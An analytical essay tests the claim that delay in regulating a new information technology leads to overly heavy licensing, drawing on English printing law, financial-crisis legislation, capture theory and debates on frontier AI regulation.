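# Does Delay in Regulating a New Information Technology Lead to Overcorrection?

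## The question and the terms needed to test it

Governments have at times required permission to print a book, operate a telegraph line or run a radio station. Since 2023 legislators have debated whether companes should need similar permission to release frontier models, the artificial intelligence (AI) models that are among the most capable at a given time. One explanation is that such rules result from delay. In this account, a government leaves a new technology alone while harm and public anger build up, then imposes much heavier rules than the problem called for. People who accept this explanation tend to conclude that modest rules now will prevent harsh ones later.

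That is a causal claim, and it must be stated more precisely before it can be tested against history. The permissive period is the time when the public uses a technology but the government either has no rules for it or does not apply them. The claim is that, for a given technology with given harms, a longer permissive period makes heavy licensing more likely. The ideal test would compare a country with the same country had it acted twenty years sooner. Since that is impossible, we have to compare different countries and periods, which differ in many ways besides the length of the delay.

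"Given harms" here means the harms that the technology is liable to do, not the damage it has done so far. Damage accumulates while a government waits, and on the delay account that damage produces the harsh law, so correcting for it would remove the effect being tested. The comparison does need to correct for differences in danger unrelated to waiting. A press in a country on the edge of civil war can do more harm than a press in a quiet one, and might attract heavy rules however promptly the government acted.

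(A permissive period is not a lawless one. General laws on fraud or libel apply throughout. For AI, *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) makes the related point that the technology mostly speeds up and transforms activities that traditional jurisdictions already cover.)

### Licensing and punishment after the fact

Licensing requires official permission before a person or firm publishes or transmits, or before a product is released. The alternative is punishment after the fact, in which anyone may act without permission but must answer in court for any harm they cause.

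English law controlled printing both before publication, through licensing, and afterwards, through prosecution for the contents. Suppose a London printer in the 1660s has a pamphlet attacking the king's ministers. The Yale law professor Thomas Emerson explains in *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint* that the Licensing Act of 1662 required the printer to enter the text with the Stationers' Company, which held a government monopoly, and get a licence from a state or church official. Printing without a licence was itself an offence, so the prosecutor did not have to show that anything was wrong with the contents. After the Act lapsed in 1695, a printer could put the same pamphlet on sale without a licence, and the state's remedy was to prosecute for seditious libel.

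The jurist William Blackstone defined a free press as the second arrangement. In discussing seditious libel in his *Commentaries* (1765-69), he wrote that a licenser becomes "the arbitrary and infallible judge of all controverted points". Under the alternative he defended, though, truth was no defence in a criminal libel case, and the court could set a fine and corporal punishment at its discretion. After licensing ended, prosecutors also used libel law more often, and courts applied it more severely.

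Emerson nonetheless thought licensing was the more restrictive tool in an open society, and most of his reasons apply beyond books. A licenser inspects everything, harmless or not, while a prosecutor looks mainly at what draws a complaint. A licenser can refuse a work with a stroke of the pen, whereas a prosecution requires money and staff and must follow the rules of a criminal trial. A work that waits for approval may be worthless by the time it is approved. Refusals attract less publicity than trials do. Licensers also tend to suppress too much because their careers depend on finding things to suppress, though here Emerson relied on "common experience" and admitted that no adequate study existed. But some publishers preferred licensing because they learned what was allowed before they risked a penalty, and Emerson granted that in a repressive state, ruthless punishment after the fact could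 do more damage than licensing.

To tell which of the two systems a country has, we have to look at how its laws operate as well as how they are worded. Minnesota once had a law that let a judge order the publishers of a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper to stop, and fine or jail them if they offended again. The law was written as punishment after the fact, but Emerson argued that any publisher who wanted to stay out of jail would have to clear doubtful articles with the judge first. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the US Supreme Court looked at how the law operated and struck it down, by five votes to four, as a restraint in advance of publication. The same approach is useful for de facto licensing, in which releases wait for official consent although no statute requires it.

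### Severity and overcorrection

A regime's severity depends on five features: whether people need permission in advance, how much activity the rules cover, how much discretion officials have, how harsh the penalties are, and how long the regime lasts. The 1662 Act was severe on most of these. It covered imports and bookselling as well as printing, capped the number of master printers at twenty, gave sweeping powers to search houses and shops, and, with renewals, ran for most of the rest of the century.

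No formula adds the five features together. A licence that every applicant gets by filling in a form may burden people less than a narrow ban backed by a long prison sentence. If one regime is heavier on nearly every feature, it can safely be ranked as heavier overall. Otherwise the ranking is a judgement that people can reasonably dispute.

A heavy regime may also be the right size for the harm. Overcorrection means a rule heavier than the harm called for, so a large correction does not qualify merely by being large. Policy scholars have a neighbouring idea, policy overreaction, which *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment* defines as policy that imposes social costs without offsetting benefits. On that definition the costs and benefits can be objective, perceived or both, which makes overreaction partly a fact and partly a matter of interpretation. *Incomplete assessments*,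 a discussion of Covid-19 policy, adds that a fair verdict has to weigh what other available policies would have done. All of this is sensible, but nobody can total up the costs and benefits of a seventeenth-century printing statute. Four cruder tests have to do the work:

- The rule reaches well beyond the harm. A government that fears sedition and therefore inspects cookery books has done this.
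- A lighter tool was available, to that government and at that time.
- The rule outlasts the harm that prompted it.
- Repeal of the rule does not bring the harm back.

The more of these tests a rule meets, the stronger the case for calling it an overcorrection, but any one of them can mislead. Officials may need broad rules to catch a harm that they cannot recognise in advance. A rule may seem to have outlasted a harm that is absent only because the rule is working. Even if the harm does not return after repeal, another law may be preventing it. Libel law stayed in force after 1695, so a calm aftermath would not show that the press needed no control at all, though it would suggest that a lighter tool had been available, which is the second test. The last two tests also require years of hindsight, and we have very little of that yet for rules on frontier models.

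### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the basic difficulty in timing regulation in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a government could control it, but knows too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time those effects are apparent, control has become "costly and slow", a phrase from the book quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. The reasons are largely social. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, people and institutions adjust their behaviour to a technology as it spreads, and groups with an interest in keeping it grow up around it and obstruct control. Legal institutions are also slow themselves, a complaint usually called the "pacing problem" and discussed in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026).

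If entrenched firms and users can obstruct control, as Collingridge's dilemma holds, one would expect late rules to be weak or never to arrive, whereas the delay claim predicts that they will be too strict. For delay to end in heavy licensing, there must be enough anger to overcome the obstruction and then push the rules too far. The proposed source of that anger is often a focusing event, a sudden and visible harm that puts a neglected problem at the top of the political agenda. Collingridge's argument does not establish whether such events have this effect, so the claim has to be tested against the historical record.

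Collingridge proposed remedies for the dilemma in his 1980 book. Genus and Stirling list them, including keeping several technical options open and choosing technologies that tolerate mistakes. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, experience since then has refuted the extreme form of the dilemma. Manufacturers put millions of polluting cars on the road before regulators began to act, but regulators did eventually bring emissions under control. In nuclear power, nobody could calculate the risk of a rare disaster with confidence, so engineers built layers of redundancy into equipment, procedures and training. Both cases involve physical harm, however. The same article finds control harder where the risk depends on how people respond to an innovation, or where the technology is a diffuse and loosely defined capability. Information technologies often fit both descriptions.

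There is also a case for strong early intervention. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) compares AI with a pandemic, in which border closures do far more good before the disease has spread than after. If some AI harms spread in the same way, the case for strong intervention may weaken over time, even as the evidence improves.

### Why a list of harsh laws proves little

Governments can act early or late, and the rules they make can be light or heavy. That gives four kinds of case:

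| | Light rules, or none | Heavy licensing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early action | Fits the delay claim | Counts against it: heavy rules without the delay |
| Late action, or none | Counts against it: delay without heavy rules | Fits the delay claim |

The usual argument for the delay claim uses only the bottom right cell, which can't show whether delay made a difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten governments waited and then imposed heavy licensing, while another thirty waited and made light rules or none. A quarter of the late governments therefore regulated heavily. If five of twenty early governments also did, the rates are equal and delay made no difference. If only one of the twenty did, the rates are 25 percent for late governments and 5 percent for early ones, and the claim looks much better.

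The late, light cases are especially easy to miss. A government that waited and then did nothing much leaves no famous statute behind.

The political scientist Barbara Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, showed how this kind of selection can lead to a false conclusion. Scholars had studied five fast-growing economies (Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico), noticed that all five repressed or co-opted organised labour, and concluded that repression helped growth. Geddes scored a much wider range of developing countries on labour repression and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. She found that slow-growing countries repressed labour as often as fast-growing ones. Differences in repression accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in growth, and more repression went with slightly slower growth.

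Another of Geddes's examples is closer in form to the delay claim. The sociologist Theda Skocpol had argued, mainly from France, Russia and China, that foreign military pressure sets off revolutions where the social structure allows it. Geddes took a group of Latin American countries with roughly the right structure and looked for revolutions within twenty years of a lost war that had brought invasion or loss of territory. Bolivia fitted the argument, with a defeat in 1935 and a revolution in 1952. Seven other defeats were not followed by revolution, and two revolutions happened without a defeat. Geddes did not call this a refutation, because the countries were not a random sample and "threat" is hard to measure. "Delay" is also hard to measure, because printing spread over decades and AI chatbots over months, so a ten-year wait is short for printing and very long for chatbots.

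A study's conclusions can also depend on when it ends. The economist Albert Hirschman ended a study of Chilean inflation in 1961, after two years of unusually low inflation, and inferred that Chile was learning to control it. Later figures showed no such learning. Similarly, a history of press control may suggest overcorrection if it ends with a harsh statute, but may suggest something different if it continues until the statute lapses.

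Choosing cases by their outcome often suits claims about necessary conditions, as *Paired comparison and theory development considerations for case selection* points out. If the claim were that heavy licensing never happens without a long delay, heavy regimes would be the right place to look, and a single early one would disprove it. The delay claim is about likelihood, so testing it requires all four cells. Close study of the harsh regimes is still useful because, as Geddes accepted, it can show how an outcome came about. Here, it could show whether the people who wrote the rules were responding to accumulated harm or to something else.

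There are too few cases for statistics, and they are not independent because governments copy one another. The better comparisons keep something constant. One kind compares several countries that face the same technology at about the same time. Another follows one country after its licensing expires or is abolished, which starts a new permissive period with the technology and much of the society unchanged.

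Three positions compete to explain the pattern. The delay view is that waiting itself produces heavy rules, because harm and anger accumulate until a government overreacts. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) come close to this in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, where they warn that Washington is adding quick fixes for AI after decades of neglect. The interests view is that rulers and incumbents (firms or guilds already established in a trade) get the rules that suit them whatever the timing. Webster (2026) raises this suspicion in *AI Has a Frankenstein Dilemma* by asking why the AI companies' own plan for regulation benefits the frontrunners. The waiting view is that a government usually does best to hold off on new rules until it understands the harm, and to rely on existing law in the meantime, as Chisholm recommends for AI in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws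 We Already Have*.

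## The case that delay leads to heavier rules

In October 2024 Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, urged governments to act on AI policy within eighteen months. Its *The case for targeted regulation* based the deadline mainly on how fast models were improving. On SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, scores had risen from about 2 percent to 49 percent in a year. The company expected the potential for misuse in hacking and in chemical and biological weapons to grow. It also warned that delay might bring "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" that would hold back progress and still fail to prevent the risks.

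Anthropic wanted narrow rules. Companies would publish their safety plans and risk test results, and the law would give them some incentive to make the plans good while adding as few other burdens as possible. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock share the worry about timing. They expect that by the time the risks are unmistakable, it will be too late for proportionate action.

Anthropic did not spell out why a late law would be a bad one. People who hold this view usually say that harm accumulates while nobody regulates, until a focusing event makes it impossible to ignore. In their account, officials who know little about the industry then have to write a law in a hurry, after the public has stopped believing the industry's promises, and they use whatever plan is at hand.

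This account is plausible, but parts of it explain only why a law comes late or why it is large. The claim that delay leads to overcorrection also requires a reason for the law to be heavier than the harm warranted.

### Institutional friction

The best-developed account of how problems pile up is *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (2005), by the political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner. Legislators can attend to only a few problems at once, and in a system with many veto points they find it hard to agree on anything. Jones and Baumgartner compare these obstacles to friction. A weak signal that something is wrong produces little or no response. The unmet need carries over to the next year and adds to the pressure, until the pressure overcomes the friction and policy changes all at once.

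American old-age pensions followed this pattern. Congress set up a small programme in 1939 and made only two very minor changes to it over the next decade, although two presidents and several advisory commissions wanted more. A 1950 law then raised benefits by 77 percent and covered far more people. Real spending grew by 3 percent in the year before the law passed, then by 25 percent and 37 percent in the two years after.

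Jones, Sulkin and Larsen tell that story in *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (2003) and then test whether it is typical. If a government responded in proportion to many independent pressures, its year-to-year changes should form a bell curve. Friction should instead produce many tiny changes and a few enormous ones. Kurtosis, a statistic that distinguishes the two patterns, is 3 for a bell curve and rises as extreme changes become more common. The researchers calculated it for budgets, statutes, congressional hearings, news coverage, elections and the stock market, using about 305,000 observations.

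The researchers expected higher kurtosis scores where agreement is harder to reach, and that is roughly what they found. The average was 6.37 for markets, elections and news coverage, 22.84 for hearings, statutes and other parts of the policy process, and 72.42 for budgets. Some results were out of order. For instance, statutes scored lower than hearings, even though passing a statute is much harder than scheduling a hearing. Kurtosis is also very sensitive to extreme values, so the researchers had to drop changes of more than 1,000 percent. Workman and Thomas (2024) describe a continuing debate about how best to measure the pattern. Still, Baumgartner et al. (2009) compared several countries and found that in each one, institutions where decisions are harder to make had higher scores.

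So governments often do little for years and then do a lot. But these figures only compare changes with one another, so they can't show whether any change was larger than the problem required. They also include deep cuts along with large increases. The pension law of 1950 was both late and very large, yet Jones and colleagues present it as a reform that had been justified all along.

### A worked example

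Suppose a technology does 1 unit of harm in its first year, 2 in its second and so on, and one unit of rules is the right response to each unit of harm. A legislature with no friction adds one unit of rules every year, while one with friction waits until the gap between harm and rules reaches 5 units and then adds 5 units at once.

| Year | Harm | Rules, no friction | Rules, friction | Rules, friction plus 50 percent overshoot |
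| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7.5 |

In year 5 the slow legislature passes a law five times as big as any the quick one has passed. The affected firms will feel this as a sudden change. Yet both countries end the year with the same rules, so friction alone makes the correction late and large but not excessive. The slow country is worse off only because of the harm it left unregulated in the first four years.

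Jones and Baumgartner built a computer simulation with much the same property, feeding a million periods of random signals through a threshold. The system responded in full to signals above the threshold but weakly or not at all to those below it, and the remainder carried over. The simulation produced the familiar mix of tiny and huge changes, but changes in real US budgets were more extreme still. They concluded that friction of this kind could not fully explain the budget data, almost certainly because the simulation left out positive feedback and the limits of human attention.

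Overcorrection occurs only if something pushes the response past the harm. The last column of the table assumes that the slow legislature overshoots by half, so it makes 7.5 units of rules where 5 would do. A quick legislature that also overshoots by half produces much less excess. It makes 1.5 units in the first year, faces a gap of only 0.5 in the second, and never exceeds the harm by more than half a unit. The slow legislature's mistake is also harder to undo. If harm levels off after year 5, it has 2.5 surplus units of rules, which stay in force if repeal requires a gap of 5, as enactment did.

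This is the most persuasive version of the delay claim, but it holds only if the mechanism makes rules heavier than the harm requires and gets stronger as the wait gets longer. If drafters add 2 surplus units of regulation to any law they write, the surplus is the same after one year's wait as after ten.

### Bandwagons and deliberate overreaction

Jones and Baumgartner propose a mechanism that would meet both conditions. When a signal is weak, opponents of change can easily block it. When it is very strong, some opponents give up and others join the push for change, demanding more than the signal warrants. To represent this, they cubed the signal, so that a signal of 0.5 produces a response of 0.125 and a signal of 2 produces a response of 8. Under that rule, a government that lets pressure build will overreact, and the longer it waits, the more it will overreact. They therefore describe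 decision makers as "continually underadjusting and then overcorrecting in an erratic path".

But the overreaction comes from the cube, which they assumed. They call its exact form arbitrary, and they wanted to see whether curves of this general type could produce the pattern in the budgets. Such curves can, but that doesn't establish that the large budget changes were excessive.

Another of their ideas is closer to that of a focusing event. Decision makers watch one indicator, neglect the rest, and panic when a neglected one becomes vivid. Their example is the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. Plenty of information had pointed to problems there, but policymakers treated it as irrelevant until photographs appeared. A shock like that can come in a technology's first year or its twentieth, but a longer wait gives it more time to happen. If the chance of a shocking event is 10 percent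 a year, there is a 41 percent chance of at least one in five years and an 88 percent chance in twenty. Waiting therefore makes it more likely that a law will follow a shock, but doesn't necessarily make that law heavier.

Leaders may also overreact on purpose. In *Deliberate disproportionate policy response*, the political scientist Moshe Maor (2019) notes that scholars tend to treat overreaction as a mistake, or at least as unintended. He thinks leaders often choose it, mostly when they are vulnerable to voters, and that it may even work. His example is the American, British and European central banks in the crisis of 2007-08, whose policies he thinks scholars cannot explain without allowing for deliberately disproportionate policy.

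One objection is that intentions are hard to observe, and a leader who panicked has good reason to call it a strategy afterwards. A defender can answer that overreaction should be most common where officials understand least if it is a mistake, but where leaders have most to fear from voters if it is deliberate. The second prediction only partly supports the delay claim. Years of visible harm could make a government vulnerable, but so could a close election or an unrelated scandal.

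### Laws passed after financial crises

Finance offers the most detailed evidence on how legislators behave after a shock. In *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, the Yale law professor Roberta Romano studies two American statutes: the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed a run of corporate accounting scandals, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which followed the global financial crisis. She argues that in both cases the press and the public demanded action before anyone understood what had gone wrong. Legislators who want to be re-elected are safer acting than doing nothing. This gives people with ready-made proposals, often devised for other problems, a chance to get them enacted.

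Romano's best example is the Sarbanes-Oxley rule that auditors must attest to a company's internal financial controls. Congress took the rule from a 1991 banking law, applied it to public companies of every size and type, and exempted the smallest firms only eight years later. The Act also required companies to have independent audit committees. Romano (2005) reviewed the research on whether such committees improve a company's performance and reported that no study had found any relation.

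Congress passed Dodd-Frank without waiting to establish what had caused the financial crisis. Representative Barney Frank, one of the law's chief architects, objected to a commission on the causes, according to The Regulatory Review's *Dodd-Frank’s Regulatory Morass*. He accepted it only after making sure that it would finish its work after the law could be enacted. The Act made companies disclose their use of minerals from conflict zones, which had nothing to do with the crisis, but did not deal with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage backers that Romano puts at the centre of the crisis. The minerals provision plainly reaches beyond the harm, which is the first test of overcorrection, but the law as a whole was too heavy in some places and too light in others, much as Anthropic feared AI regulation would be.

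Romano also points out that Dodd-Frank runs to 848 pages and Sarbanes-Oxley to 66, compared with 37 for the Banking Act of 1933. These page counts are weak evidence for her argument. Congress passed the 1933 Act in the depths of the Depression, so a crisis does not always produce a long law. Length is also a better measure of a law's complexity than of its severity.

Romano does not think the problem is that legislators lack expertise. She points to the Basel accords, in which central bankers and bank regulators set common rules on how much capital banks must hold. Specialists negotiated the second accord from 1998 to 2004, without the pressure of a crisis in their own banks. Yet in her account, the accords encouraged banks around the world to hold large amounts of the mortgage assets that later collapsed. She concludes that financial markets change too fast for anyone to regulate them with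 confidence. If so, calm and expert rulemaking does not guarantee good rules, although the Basel rules failed by steering banks towards danger rather than by being too heavy.

In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, the Columbia law professor John Coffee (2012) draws almost the opposite conclusion from the same history. Ordinary investors are numerous and badly organised, so the smaller, better organised financial industry gets its way in normal times, and only a crisis lets reformers beat it. Once the crisis fades, regulators implement the law half-heartedly, enforcement weakens and legislators gradually weaken the text. Coffee calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve". He accepts that laws passed in a crisis contain flaws, but he expects those flaws to disappear quickly. On this view, a law that looks excessive may be making up for years in which the rules were too light.

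Romano replies that labour unions, public pension funds and plaintiffs' lawyers are powerful in quiet times too, and that businesses often disagree among themselves. She adds that Congress was slow to soften the internal-controls rule, taking eight years. *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* (Romano, 2014) goes further and describes a one-way ratchet in which each crisis adds regulation that later legislators find very hard to remove.

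The record since then fits neither view perfectly. Coffee (2018) observes that American financial legislation and regulation had moved almost entirely towards deregulation since 2012, which is hard to reconcile with a one-way ratchet. Dodd-Frank was also slow to take effect. Romano reports that four years after enactment, regulators had finalised only 52 percent of the 398 rules it required and had not proposed 24 percent. She blames bad drafting and heavy lobbying by everyone affected. Particular provisions can stay in force for years while the overall burden shrinks, so Romano may be right about the internal-controls rule and Coffee about the general trend.

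A more basic problem for the delay claim is that Congress had regulated banks and securities heavily since the 1930s, yet in 2002 and 2010 it still passed the kind of hurried law that early action is supposed to prevent. Romano objects to haste after the crash, and would ideally have legislators wait until they understood what had happened. She doubts they ever will, so she proposes that crisis laws carry sunset clauses. She gives good reasons to expect poorly aimed laws after a shock, but she does not show that a longer period without rules makes those laws heavier.

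### Distrust

Delay may also lead to heavier rules by eroding trust. If people think an industry will cheat them, they may want officials to check every firm in advance, including the honest ones. In *Regulation and Distrust*, Aghion, Algan and colleagues (2010) found that countries where people trust one another less tend to regulate more, including in product and labour markets.

Their main measure of regulation counts the steps a person must complete before legally opening a business, which suits this subject because such steps are a form of permission in advance. They measured distrust with an international survey that asked whether most people can be trusted or whether "you need to be very careful in dealing with people". Across 57 countries, distrust accounted for about a third of the variation in the number of steps. The link remained after they adjusted for income, education and population.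 By their estimate, a country where 80 percent of people are distrustful requires about 77 percent more steps than a similar country where 40 percent are. They found a comparable link for people who had no confidence at all in major companies, which is more relevant to the claim about delay.

They explain the pattern with a simple model. Each person grows up either civic or uncivic and may then start a business. An uncivic entrepreneur does more harm, for example by polluting, than the business can ever be worth. Voters can't tell the two types apart, so if they expect many uncivic entrepreneurs, they vote to make everyone get permission to start a business. Voters do this even when the officials who grant permission take bribes, because they fear unchecked entrepreneurs more. Heavy regulation and corruption then give people less reason to be civic, which keeps distrust high. A society can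 therefore settle into a stable state of either trust and light rules or distrust and heavy rules.

The correlation does not establish causation. Aghion and colleagues concede that they cannot cleanly isolate the effect of trust, since the things that shape it, such as religion or an inherited legal tradition, may also shape regulation directly. The correlation also does not hold among poor countries. The researchers respond with individual-level evidence that distrustful people are more likely to want government control of the economy, even where they realise that the government is corrupt.

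Aghion and colleagues also look at the end of socialism in eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, when governments abruptly removed many controls in societies with little trust. This comes closest to a test of how a permissive period affects public opinion. Their model predicts that people would then want more government control than before, and the surveys support this. But in 1999, about a decade after socialism fell, some of these countries still had unusually light rules for their level of distrust. Aghion and colleagues say these countries had not yet settled into a stable state, which leaves open whether heavy rules would eventually follow.

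Of the possible mechanisms, distrust best fits the delay claim. It explains why voters would accept rules that burden honest firms, and it could plausibly deepen with every year of unchecked harm, though evidence for that deepening is missing. Aghion and colleagues averaged their trust figures over surveys from 1981 to 2003 and compared whole countries, so they could not tell whether an industry loses the public's trust because a government leaves it alone. In their model, heavy regulation also breeds distrust, so a government that imposed strict licensing early could start the same cycle.

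Acting early with modest rules might not protect trust either. Percy, Dragicevic and colleagues (2021), in *Accountability in AI*, give some contested examples of badly timed regulation. One is the sale of radioactive drinks in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, where rules came too late to prevent harm. Another is nuclear power, where they suggest that weak early rules may have given people a false sense of security, and that when accidents happened the public turned against the industry even though better safeguards were by then in place.

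## The case that the interests of rulers and firms decide

English monarchs supported the printing press when it arrived in the 1470s and later restricted it. On the delay view, they restricted it in response to harm that had built up since. Ali Ekber Cinar (2025), in *Understanding technology regulation through history*, attributes the change to the interests of the people who made the rules. If that is right, the length of the delay may matter little.

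Cinar, a doctoral candidate in law at McGill University, follows English printing law from the 1470s to the Statute of Anne, the copyright act of 1710. The article combines legal history with the *longue durée* approach of the French historian Fernand Braudel, which gives more weight to slow structural forces than to single events. Cinar finds four regularities:

- Regulators supported the new technology at first and constrained it once it threatened their interests.
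- Rules often came out of dealings between interest groups, and the balance depended on whether the groups pursued separate aims or formed alliances.
- Once groups had formed an alliance, only a disruptive event from outside could correct the result.
- Economic power determined who influenced the rules.

Cinar concludes that a group needed both money and a direct stake in the technology to influence how the state regulated it, and that a wide range of groups had to take part to prevent monopoly and censorship.

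The delay view also predicts support followed by constraint, so the order of events can't show which explanation is right. The explanations differ in the effect they attribute to shocks, because the delay view is that a shock brings heavy rules, while in Cinar's account political upheaval helped to undo an alliance that the Crown and the Stationers' Company had already formed.

Cinar admits four limits. Early modern England was very different from today's world, and AI operates at a scale and speed without precedent, so Cinar offers patterns to look for rather than prescriptions. Cinar does not assume that officials enforced early modern laws as consistently as modern ones. The article relies mainly on secondary sources, and it focuses on developments that historians often discuss or that best illustrate broad patterns. An author who selects episodes that way is likely to find patterns. The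 enforcement limit matters even more, because years in which nobody applied a harsh statute would count as part of the permissive period.

### How an industry acquires regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation for themselves and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Economists came to call this the capture theory, and it explains why money and a direct stake should count for so much.

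According to this argument, established firms usually prefer rules that keep rivals out, because a government subsidy would attract newcomers who take a share of it. Stigler's example was the American quota system for imported oil, which cost the country about $5 billion a year in higher prices. A cash payment of $2.5 billion would have been worth as much to the industry, but existing refiners would have had to share it with every new one. A licence is an especially effective barrier because anyone who practises without one commits a crime.

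The people who pay for such rules have little reason to resist them. The oil quotas cost each of roughly 200 million Americans about $25 a year. Hardly anyone would study oil policy to save $25, while a refiner with millions at stake would gladly hire lobbyists. Voters also choose a representative for many policies at once, so someone who dislikes the quotas may still vote for a candidate who supports them. And a representative who refuses favours to ten large industries gives all ten a reason to back an opponent. Industries supply votes and resources such as campaign contributions in return for the rules they want.

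Firms have trouble organising too, because each would rather let the others pay for the lobbying. Stigler conjectured that this problem is smaller in concentrated industries. He also expected an industry to do worse when its opponents are few and well organised.

He tested the theory on American trucking, which began to compete with the railways for long-distance freight in the 1920s. By the early 1930s every state limited the size and weight of trucks. The weight limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where railways hauled freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks, and where the roads were better. Those three factors accounted for about half of the variation among states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Trucks carried only about 4 percent of intercity freight in 1930, so an older industry was using regulation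 against a new technology before it had spread far.

But the public also has a good reason to keep heavy trucks off bad roads. In a reassessment of Stigler's article, Carrigan and Coglianese conclude that he overstated the power of business and did not rule out that rules serve the public.

Stigler also tested the timing of regulation. For eleven occupations, including lawyers and barbers, he tried to predict the year in which each state first required a licence. He expected larger and more urban occupations to get licensing sooner because they had more votes and could organise more easily. All nine statistically significant results pointed that way, but more than half of the results were not significant, and the two factors did not explain more than a third of the variation in any occupation. This is weak support, but the test is still relevant because it treats the date of licensing as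 a result of political power. If Stigler is right, strong incumbents get their licences early, and regulating sooner does not prevent heavy rules.

Large firms can also gain from rules that don't formally exclude anyone. Reason's *The age of stupid—and self-serving—AI regulation is here!* (2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg telling Congress in 2018 that a company of Facebook's size has the resources to comply with more rules, while a smaller one just starting out may struggle. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) warns that heavy compliance costs could entrench the large AI laboratories in the same way, and Merchant, in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, accuses Anthropic of trying to write its own laws. But rules do not always favor the largest firms. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 percent of the oil they used and the largest only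 3.8 percent, because small firms had more influence in politics than in the market.

### How one licence can serve a ruler and a guild

Rulers may restrict a technology to protect their own revenue. Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, model a ruler who takes a share of the country's output. A new technology raises output, but people may use it to undermine the ruler's legitimacy, which reduces the share the ruler can collect. The ruler therefore allows the amount of use that brings in the most revenue.

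In the model, revenue is proportional to θe^(γθ). Here θ is output compared with its level without the technology, and γ is the effect on the ruler's legitimacy, which is negative if the technology is a threat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unrestricted printing would double output:

| Threat to the ruler | Ruler's share under free use | Ruler's revenue under free use | Ruler's best policy |
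| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slight (γ = −0.2) | Falls 18 percent | Rises 64 percent | Allow all uses |
| Serious (γ = −0.8) | Falls 55 percent | Falls 10 percent | Allow only uses that raise output by up to 25 percent |
| Grave (γ = −1.2) | Falls 70 percent | Falls 40 percent | Ban it |

The formula has no term for elapsed time. The ruler does best to ban a technology immediately if it is a grave threat from the start, and can leave a harmless one alone indefinitely.

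Coşgel and his co-authors use the model to explain why the Ottoman sultans adopted firearms quickly but did not authorize printing in Ottoman Turkish until 1729. Firearms strengthened the army that kept the sultans in power, whereas printing threatened the religious authorities who gave them legitimacy. In this account, the sultans imposed heavy rules early and relaxed them only once they had other sources of legitimacy. However, a historian's essay quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023) argues that the available sources do not support the belief that sultans banned printing, and traces that belief to early modern European scholars. If so, the Ottomans may have been slow to adopt printing even though it was little regulated.

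A ruler who wants control and a guild that wants a monopoly can both gain from the same restriction on printing. Suppose 200 people own presses and a king fears sedition. Watching 200 shops is expensive. If he restricts printing to 20 members of a guild, he has fewer shops to watch, and the members will look for illegal presses without his paying them, because those presses take their customers. The guild gets its monopoly, and readers pay more for fewer books.

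Robertson, in *Censorship and Conflict in Seventeenth-Century England*, describes roughly this bargain between the Crown and the Stationers' Company, although Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on the Stationers' Royal Charter 1557*, doubts that censorship was the main reason for the Company's charter. The economist Thomas Hazlett has argued that politicians and broadcasters made a similar bargain in American radio.

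Such a bargain could also explain why licensing reaches well beyond the harm, which is one of the tests of overcorrection. A king who fears sedition has no use for control over cookery books, but the guild can make money from it, and the king's part of the bargain is to give the guild a monopoly.

### Where the predictions differ

The delay view predicts that severity rises with the length of the permissive period. The interests view predicts that severity follows the threat to those in power and the lobbying of incumbents, however long the wait. In many cases both views predict the same thing:

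| Length of wait | Threat to rulers, or pressure from incumbents | Delay view | Interests view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | Strong | Light rules | Heavy rules |
| Long | Weak | Heavy rules | Light rules |
| Long | Strong | Heavy rules | Heavy rules |
| Short | Weak | Light rules | Light rules |

Only the cases in the top two rows can help distinguish between the two views. A harsh law that follows a long wait, in a country with a frightened government and a rich guild, supports both views equally well.

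The interests view also implies that, within one country, rules should tighten when the government feels endangered and loosen when it feels safe, even as the technology ages. Fredrick Siebert reached much the same conclusion in 1952 from three centuries of English press history. He proposed that restraints increase as the stresses on the government and on society increase. According to *Siebert's Second Proposition in the Twenty-first Century*, this has become a guiding principle in the study of free expression. But Siebert derived it from English history, so that history can't serve as an independent test of it.

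Modern coups offer a separate test of whether threatened governments repress the media, and the results are mixed. *Coups and the Dynamics of Media Freedom* (Bjørnskov, Freytag and Gutmann, 2022) covers 160 countries from 1950 to 2020. It finds that media freedom declined after successful coups against democracies, except where the government's share of the economy was very small. Media freedom usually did not decline after failed coups, even though a government that has just survived a coup has good reason to feel threatened. Turkey was an exception, as its government closed over a hundred media outlets after the failed coup of 2016. However, the paper also reports an earlier study of 23 African countries by VonDoepp and Young, which found that harassment of the media increased when coup plots came to light. Neither study is about licensing a new technology, but together they suggest that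 a threat sometimes leads to repression and that a lot depends on who holds power afterwards.

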